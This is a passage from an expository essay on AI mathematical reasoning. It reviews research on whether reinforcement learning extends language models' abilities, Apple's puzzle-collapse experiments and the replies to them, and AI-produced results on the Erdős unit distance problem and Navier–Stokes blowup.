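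The ceiling did not apply to distillation, in which developers train a small model on a stronger model's written solutions. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts each was given, so the small network could hold more ability than reinforcement learning had brought out.

The claim that an ability was "already in" the base model also depends on how many attempts we allow. As with Levin's search, even random typing would solve any checkable problem given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. That reply is reasonable for school contests, where their data show that training greatly reduced the computation needed without extending the range of problems the model could solve. But they trained small models for a few hundred steps. Raising the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32 slightly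 improved results when many attempts were allowed in testing, and they left open whether much larger training runs would eventually produce models that outperform the base model.

### Right answers from wrong working

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. Models don't guess evenly across that range, but a high score after many attempts could still involve a good deal of luck.

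Yue and colleagues had anticipated this. They removed the AIME problems that were easiest to guess and read the successful solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was unclear, but it reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on five of the other six. The trained model did so on four out of six. The base model therefore sometimes solved hard problems by valid reasoning, but the sample is too small to show how often luck helped.

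In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked far more solutions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the working were correct. They used a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to judge each solution's working several times, and inspected doubtful cases by hand.

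When Wen and colleagues counted only final answers, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they also required correct working, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger for 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier tests the difference was small, perhaps because the base model could already solve those problems or had seen them in pretraining. The trained model did no better on Minerva, possibly because training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers had not prepared it for physics.

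The AIME result relies on a language model's judgments, but Wen and colleagues also found gains in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, further reinforcement learning raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model even when the model had many attempts at each problem. This model had already learned from a stronger one by distillation. Yue and colleagues had found no such gain with other models and training recipes, so the ceiling they measured was not a general property of reinforcement learning.

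### Longer training and fairer measurement

Yue and colleagues had suggested that more training might change the result. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews two attempts to do better, both refinements of the same training method. ProRL trained for much longer, with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model and periodic resets. Its developers reported solutions that they could not obtain by sampling the base model, with the largest gains where the base model had been weakest. Another team noticed that GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that are already common, so they gave extra reward to unlikely correct ones. Their model then proved more theorems when allowed many attempts at each.

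Tu and colleagues mainly argue that many reported gains from this training are less certain than they look. Some evaluations give the trained model many attempts and the base model only a few. Some test problems have leaked into the training data, so a high score may come from memory. Training also makes models less likely to leave a question unanswered. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, left 81. On the questions both attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, a real but moderate gain. On the questions only R1 attempted, its accuracy was modest.

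When Tu and colleagues matched the conditions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. This result strengthens the case for comparing models at equal numbers of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did, and weakens any conclusion for or against new abilities that is based on older test problems.

### Does the training create new abilities? Experiments from 2026

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided problems the models might already have seen by generating tasks in four unusual algebraic systems, one of which adds steps along a line with the distances written in a letter code. They trained small models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the test tasks that a model had failed all 128 times before training, 22.6% were solved at least one time in eight after training, and the average success rate on these newly solvable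 tasks was about 60%.

They explain this by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a five-step chain with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the accuracy per step to 70%, it completes the chain about 17% of the time. The model can then do a task that it almost never completed before, even though it hasn't learned a five-step method.

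A sceptic could answer that a success rate of 0.24% is not zero. A model at that level would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but with some 1,200 attempts it would probably succeed at least once. This objection weakens as problems require more steps. For twenty steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about one in 29 billion to one in 1,250. A company could easily afford enough attempts to find the solution with the trained model, but nobody could afford enough with the base model. For long problems, then, making familiar steps more reliable can produce gains that we might have expected only from a new ability.

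Alongside these gains, some of the Llama and Gemma models became worse at single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models lost little. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to a training goal that rewards the average result without protecting each skill.

Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them. They then applied ordinary GRPO, and repeated the whole procedure three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed every attempt in 538 cases. After training, 226 of these became solvable, but 38 cases that the base models had solved no longer were, leaving 350 unsolved.

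Individual models varied widely around the average of −0.5 for ordinary training. On AIME 2025, GRPO alone raised Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7% at 256 attempts, outperforming the assisted method. On AIME 2024, it lowered a Llama model from 53.3% to 36.7%. Each contest has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to about five to seven problems. The results don't support a general rule that reinforcement learning either extends or narrows what a model can do. Cai and colleagues do show that a very small amount of outside help can restart reinforcement learning. But because the assisted method used solutions from a stronger model, they don't show that reinforcement learning could have made the same gains alone.

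Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in a solution the training makes a difference. Their base model, which had 4 billion adjustable numbers, solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, and its trained version solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models favoured different next tokens (words or fragments of words). This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

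This fits the view that training mostly steers abilities the base model already has. The word "few" in the paper's subtitle could mislead, though. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per solution, and each choice changed everything the base model wrote afterwards. The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. So at least some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured is an avoidable side effect, although Zhang and colleagues had to run both models at every step to avoid it.

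All these experiments used small models, and the companies with the largest models have published much less about how training affects them. Yue and colleagues' measurements hold for the models and training recipes they tested. They do not show that reasoning models in general were near a limit, because a stronger base model starts with a higher ceiling and several changes to the training raised it further. By late 2026, larger systems had solved problems that no human had solved, so any remaining ceiling was not below the best human work in those cases.

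### Puzzles that can grow without limit

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted tasks they could make harder step by step without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles and wrote simulators that checked every move.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
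- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a line must change places by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team gave each model 25 attempts at every puzzle size and, where possible, compared reasoning models with versions that answered without extended reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better and used less text. On harder puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero.

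The models' reasoning grew longer at first as the puzzles got larger, but near the point of collapse it unexpectedly began to get shorter, although the models were mostly far below their limit of about 64,000 tokens. This effect was strongest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Even when the models were given a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and only had to follow it, their performance collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

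### How small errors add up

A small, constant error rate can cause much of a sudden collapse in accuracy. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the probability of success.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
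|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 44% |

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticise the Apple team for not comparing its results with this calculation. The calculation fits part of the data well. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it should succeed 43% of the time with seven disks and only 3% with nine. On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though accuracy per move is unchanged.

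A constant error rate per move doesn't explain other results. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would almost always solve the smallest puzzles, but Claude could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake should come at about the same point whatever the number of disks, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that three-pair River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, and therefore in training data. If so, the models of early 2025 relied on familiar patterns more than their contest scores implied.

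The Apple team repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 always choosing its most probable next token. The model then failed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before, so random word choice did not cause the failure.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiment had confused failing to solve a puzzle with failing to type out the solution. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. This explains failures on the largest puzzles, but models had started to fail at seven or eight disks, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen answers that models sometimes choose to stop early, and cites an output that includes a note about cutting the list short. But this does not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found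 early in the lists, after about 40 of the 255 moves with eight disks.

Lawsen's strongest objection concerned River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing those cases. They dropped the cases from the revised paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, and noted that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists. The main finding therefore still held, and they published it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, at the end of 2025.

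Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they almost always wrote a correct one, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The Apple team replied that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about whether a model can reason through the steps. That justifies excluding tools from a test of unaided reasoning, but it is less relevant to whether an AI system can solve a defined problem, because the checker accepts a list of moves however the system produced it.

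Khan and colleagues tested models on River Crossing with and without tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed the puzzle with five pairs, and in some attempts it declared solvable versions impossible. When it could run code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the mistake and switched to another method. GPT-4o, a model without long reasoning, had the same tools but produced an invalid solution to the 20-pair puzzle. These are individual demonstrations, not a controlled trial, but they suggest that the tools helped most when the model used them to check its own work.

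Checking moves can make a model much more likely to complete a long task. If errors are independent, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of writing all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly without feedback. If a simulator rejects each wrong move and the model can try again, it needs only about one extra try on average over the whole puzzle. Without a simulator, the model could produce each move three times and take the majority answer. This would take three times the computation and raise the chance of success to about 99.7%. The gain would be smaller if the model tended to repeat the same mistakes.

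Lean provides this kind of feedback for proofs, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far longer than any solution the Apple team asked for. With a checker that can reject a bad step during the work, a system can complete a very long proof without being able to write thousands of correct steps unaided. The Fermat proof therefore does not show that a model now has that ability.

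## The unit distance problem, May 2026

The puzzles in the Apple experiments had known solutions. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had answered a previously open question, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give 8 pairs at unit distance, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. For large n, a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is 1/5, a point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and from those three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Away from the edges, each point then has 12 neighbours at unit distance instead of four.

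With a carefully chosen spacing, the number of pairs grows like

n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that the maximum would eventually fall below n^1.01, n^1.001 and so on for any fixed exponent above 1. He could prove only that it was at most a constant times n^(3/2), using the fact that two unit circles cross in at most two points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered this exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since.

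Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Most mathematicians in combinatorial geometry believed it was true, but the model disproved it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains and discusses the model's answer. In it, Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, writes that every mathematician in the field had probably thought about the problem.

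### How the construction beats the grid

Erdős's grid works because of how some primes factor in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. For example, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 can give (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. These are different steps on the grid with the same length, √65.

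Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps, but it also multiplies their squared length by that prime, so the grid needs roughly p times as many points to contain them, where p is the prime. The suitable primes are 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and so on. Each doubling therefore requires multiplying the number of points by a larger factor than the last, and the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

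The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. It used number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations. Let f measure the size of the field, with f = 1 for the Gaussian case. In the fields the model chose, each of t fixed primes splits into f pairs of factors, so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. Factorisation is not always unique in such fields, which makes some choices unusable. At least (2ᵗ/H)ᶠ choices remain, where H is a constant, and each gives a step of length exactly 1.

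The points sit in a space with f complex coordinates, and each step has length 1 in every coordinate. The construction keeps the points in a bounded region and projects them onto one coordinate, which is an ordinary plane. No two points land in the same place, and the unit steps are still one unit long. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* shows that, for constants B and γ = t log 2 − log H,

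number of points n ≤ e^(Bf), and average neighbours per point ≥ e^(γf/2) ≥ n^(γ/2B).

The number of neighbours is therefore at least a fixed power of n, which Erdős thought impossible. The argument requires an infinite sequence of fields in which f grows while H stays below 2ᵗ. Number theorists already knew how to build such a sequence using a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich.

### What 0.014 in the exponent means

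The model proved that some fixed gain in the exponent exists but did not calculate it. A paper by Alon and colleagues simplifies the proof and gives a gain of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that paper, then sharpened each step and reached 0.014.

For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, and for 10¹⁰⁰ points it is about 25. The old grid does far better at these sizes. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* estimates the grid's gain at about n^(log 2/log log n), which is in the trillions for 10¹⁰⁰ points. If we compare only these leading terms, the new construction overtakes the grid when n has around 10²¹ digits. It still refutes the conjecture, which concerned how the maximum eventually grows.

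The exact growth rate is still unknown. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, raised the gain to 0.0152 by searching for better parameters. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of bounds, lists unverified claims of up to 0.0358, several of them produced with ChatGPT's help. According to the same table, Sawin showed that this method cannot take the exponent beyond about 1.243, which is below the upper bound of 1.333.

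### Earlier AI work on Erdős problems

Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected more than 1,200 of them in an online database. AI companies and amateurs began using it as a test in 2025. Some early successes turned out to be literature searches. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (vzocca, *A Discovery by Accident?*). Bloom found that the model had located published solutions that were missing from his database, and the executive deleted the post.

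Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a similar case. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem by a language model alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. "Open" in the database meant only that Bloom had not yet heard of a solution. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it does not show that a model can produce a proof itself.

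Barreto and Price had more success in January with problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof, nobody could find an earlier one, and a separate AI tool, Aristotle, verified the logic. They had noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price also gave each proposed proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the proof seemed to hold.

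In systematic runs, AI systems solved only a small share of the problems. Also in January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems marked as open. It had solved four and found old solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of each problem attempted, each solution cost about 39 times as much.

Most of these problems had received little attention. Bloom worried that people were starting to dismiss all of Erdős's problems as trivial, so in April 2026 he published a list of ten important ones, including the unit distance problem. OpenAI announced its disproof about a month later.

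### How the model found the proof

OpenAI says it was testing a new general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem, and it had not given the model a scaffold (surrounding software that organises a search through proof strategies). An AI system wrote the prompt, which asked for a complete proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. The prompt did not suggest which answer was correct or mention number fields.

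The model replied with a complete argument a few pages long. OpenAI's mathematicians examined it only after an AI grading system rated it very likely correct. They edited the proof with AI help and sent it to outside specialists, who confirmed it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a stricter check, a 14,831-line Lean proof of the main theorem that assumes two earlier published results. In *Erdos90*, plby has also published a Lean version of the model's original argument.

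OpenAI published the model's final answer word for word, but only a rewritten summary of its working. The summary includes many failed constructions, some based on high-dimensional cubes, roots of unity and finite fields. It then raises the possibility that an optimal arrangement might require algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be "a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, a number theorist who helped check the proof, found that most of the working was an attempt to disprove the conjecture. The summary shows which ideas the model considered, but it is weaker evidence of how the search went, because outsiders have not seen the original working.

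Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the result "clearly impressive", but in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* he objected that OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the model, what the run cost or how many attempts had failed. He also quoted the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and turned it into a proof. The published answer contradicts this, since it is already a full proof. According to the blog Computational Complexity, Marcus also considers the result AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. People did choose the collection of problems and improve the write-up, but there is no sign that they supplied any step of the original argument.

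The objection about failed attempts is stronger, and OpenAI has answered only part of it. After checking the proof, the company ran the model on the problem again with different amounts of computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest amount, so the proof was not a rare accident. But OpenAI measured this rate on a problem it already knew the model could solve, and the announcement does not disclose how many other problems the model failed to solve. The cost is also uncertain, since EPRINC's *LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (2026) gives about 32 hours and $1,000 without a source.

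Other models have come close with some help. Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access, passing partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, the system had produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's model, though unlike that model it used a scaffold.

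### Does a new combination of old tools count?

Nobody seriously disputes that the proof used existing tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier number theorists, and note that others had used similar sequences of fields to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The new step here was to let the size of the field grow without limit. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of Alon's co-authors, also criticises the AI-written paper for failing to credit closely related work.

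The new step is less obvious than it looks in hindsight. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to take more and more points from one larger field. Sawin explains that this gives the same growth rate as the grid whichever field is used, so there was no apparent reason to try ever larger fields. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but such constructions involve many interacting choices and often fail.

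According to Bloom, a mathematician who could have found the proof would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect number fields to help, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Wood thinks the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one, though without the model's answer they had no particular reason to look.

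vzocca draws a more sceptical conclusion. On this view, a language model combines fragments of its training data without any means of telling truth from error, so a correct proof and an invented citation come from the same process, and only human checking separates them. But the AI grader had already rated the proof as probably correct before any mathematician read it, and a process that was blind to truth would be unlikely to produce a valid proof of this difficulty in half of its runs. We don't know how often the grader approves false proofs, so vzocca's concern about the burden of checking is more persuasive than the argument from luck.

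Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers called the result a milestone and said he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. But he had first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He thought a proof would need a major new idea, but that a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things.

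To make this difference more precise, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

because someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, much as Levin's search tries every program. For the unit distance problem, the hints might include looking for a counterexample and trying number fields of increasing size. Gowers guesses that they would be fairly short in total. He thinks that Guth and Katz's 2010s solution of Erdős's related problem on distinct distances would need many more, because it brought several surprising ideas into the subject.

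By this measure, inventing new tools differs from combining known ones in degree. Replacing ten bits of hints means searching about a thousand possibilities, while replacing forty means searching about a trillion. A sceptic can therefore accept that the model was creative and still doubt that the same approach will reach proofs that need much longer hints. That objection is better than saying the model only recombined what it knew, which is also true of a good deal of admired human work. Soon after the announcement, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products. Computational Complexity remarks that the ideas for that result also existed already, but the right combination was hard to find. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* observes that a graduate student who had disproved the unit distance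 conjecture in this way would now be a celebrity.

If finding a hard and valuable combination counts as creativity in people, it should count here too. The result shows that a general reasoning model could solve at least one famous problem without the surrounding search system that AlphaProof had needed. It does not show that a model can develop a new body of theory, and Bloom notes that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. We also can't tell whether OpenAI needed a breakthrough in AI to build the model, because the company did not publish its training method.

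Models have since contributed ideas that mathematicians describe as new. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), a July paper on a related question, also uses number fields. Its acknowledgments credit GPT-5.6 Pro alone with the "decisive new idea" that improved an exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, the best possible value. In May, Gowers predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss afterwards as easier than expected.

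## The Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026

The unit distance proof came from a single model working without a scaffold. In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work, running on a stronger model, on the much more famous question of whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. The agents proved that it can. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution.

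### The four official statements

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The term (u · ∇)u appears because the fluid carries its own motion, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The viscous term νΔu evens out differences in speed. Without it, the equations become the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid. Mathematicians wanted to know whether viscosity always prevents the motion from concentrating without limit.

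Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the problem, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

- **A.** With no outside force, every smooth starting flow in unbounded space stays smooth forever.
- **B.** The same holds for flows that repeat periodically through space.
- **C.** In unbounded space, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
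- **D.** The same happens for some periodic flow and force.

A proof of breakdown may therefore include an external force on the fluid, provided that the force is smooth and fades at large distances. OpenAI's system proved statements C and D, which met the official terms but left open whether a fluid could break down without an external force.

Fefferman thought that standard methods were inadequate and that the problem probably needed "some deep, new ideas". In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), Terence Tao explained part of the difficulty. He altered the equations while keeping their energy law and almost all the general estimates mathematicians use, and showed that the altered equations break down. A proof of smoothness therefore can't rely only on those tools, because it would also apply to the altered equations, where smoothness fails.

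This result blocked one approach to A and B, but few people expected C or D to be true either. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity (the technical term for such a breakdown).

### A vortex that shrinks to a point

We can easily find the force f that produces any given flow by putting the flow into the equations and calculating f. But a flow whose speed becomes infinite normally needs an infinite force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs such a flow in which the enormous terms in the equations cancel so closely that the remaining force stays smooth.

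The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex. Near the centre it spirals inwards and escapes up and down along the axis. Fluid that moves inwards spins faster, and although viscosity carries some of the spin back out, the inflow keeps replacing it. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the core of the vortex changes roughly as follows:

radius ∝ τ^(1/2), height ∝ τ^(1/2 − h), speed ∝ τ^(−1/2 − h),

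where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the radius shrinks tenfold, the height shrinks by slightly less, and the speed grows by slightly more than tenfold. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed:

τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

This falls to zero as τ does, so the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

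Momentum does not balance in a ring around the core, where the fast vortex has to join a slower outer flow, and a force that made up the difference would become infinite. The proof adds bursts of fine ripples in the ring. A tiny outside force starts each burst, and the ripples then grow by drawing energy from shear, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. Fluid moving outwards in a ripple can carry more spin than fluid moving inwards, so the ripples transport momentum even though their velocities average to zero around the ring. Two families of ripples, which carry spin and vertical momentum in different proportions, together supply the missing transport.

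The shear also squeezes the ripples to shorter wavelengths, which viscosity damps more strongly. Halving the wavelength quadruples the damping, so each burst eventually dies away.

The argument is about 165 pages long. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, kept two of its ideas and rebuilt much of the rest. One is a way to adjust the vortex in one region without disturbing it elsewhere, and the other is the use of two ripple families to supply the missing momentum. Their version is still more than 100 pages long. They also show that the force can be as weak as we like, though not zero, if the fluid is already moving at the start. Within three months, human experts had picked out the main ideas of the AI-written proof and improved on its construction.

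### From the first prompt to the proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message other agents in the same group.

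The researchers gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so nobody had to know in advance whether smooth flows could break down. The right answer is a one-bit hint in Gowers's measure of difficulty, and trying both answers takes about twice as much computation as trying only the true one.

The agents also received some easier problems. One was whether the Euler equations can break down without an outside force, and nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* sets out the method. The proof starts from a smooth flow and adds a faint wave with a very short wavelength. The flow's shear amplifies the wave until the wave's own shear is stronger, and that shear then amplifies a still finer wave. Infinitely many of these stages fit into a finite time. The waves are so faint at the beginning that the starting flow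 is smooth even with all of them included.

The Euler result surprised the researchers and persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave the agents the Euler proof. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them in new prompts.

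One of the groups that received this guidance, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. Those hours include the 50 spent on Euler, so the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38 hours.

GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model that OpenAI sells to the public, then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean. Unlike AlphaProof, the agents seem to have used Lean only after they had a complete argument, so they apparently had to judge without it which partial results to trust. An error rate that made long lists of moves fail in the Apple experiments did not prevent a correct proof here, perhaps because thousands of agents could check one another's work.

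### What the run cost

OpenAI reports that the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, of which about 130 billion went into solving Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. That is $50 per million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes part comes to

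130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million.

OpenAI's executives gave a similar figure, telling reporters that the solution had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million. But the $6.5 million is a rough estimate, because it uses the selling price of a different model and leaves out the cost of the text the agents read.

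The work averaged 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent across 10,000 agents. The other 170 billion tokens, worth about $8.5 million at the same price, went to other problems. Of these, OpenAI announced a solution only to the Euler question. The total of $15 million is therefore the appropriate estimate of what it costs to attempt a set of famous problems without knowing which one will be solved.

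The system was superhuman in that it solved a problem no human had solved, but it did not compete with anyone on equal terms. A large company could afford the computation for this problem even if its only motive was curiosity, whereas a sceptic could have said in 2025 that solving a Millennium problem by computation would be impractically expensive.

### The mathematics that came before

Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to construct breakdowns by hand. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force it needs. Suppose we already have a coarse flow, u₁, that needs the force f₁. We add a much finer flow, u₂, which changes the force by f₂:

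N(u₁ + u₂) = f₁ + f₂.

If u₂ is fairly large but f₂ is tiny, we can repeat the step with finer and finer additions. The total flow then breaks down, and with enough care the total force stays smooth.

Getting a smooth force was the hard part. When Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa applied the method to the Euler equations, their estimates let them differentiate the force once but not twice. The prize problem requires a force that can be differentiated any number of times. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu note that the pair had come closer on a simpler equation for fluid seeping through porous rock, where they obtained a force that was smooth in space. With colleagues, the pair had also produced breakdowns in a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity.

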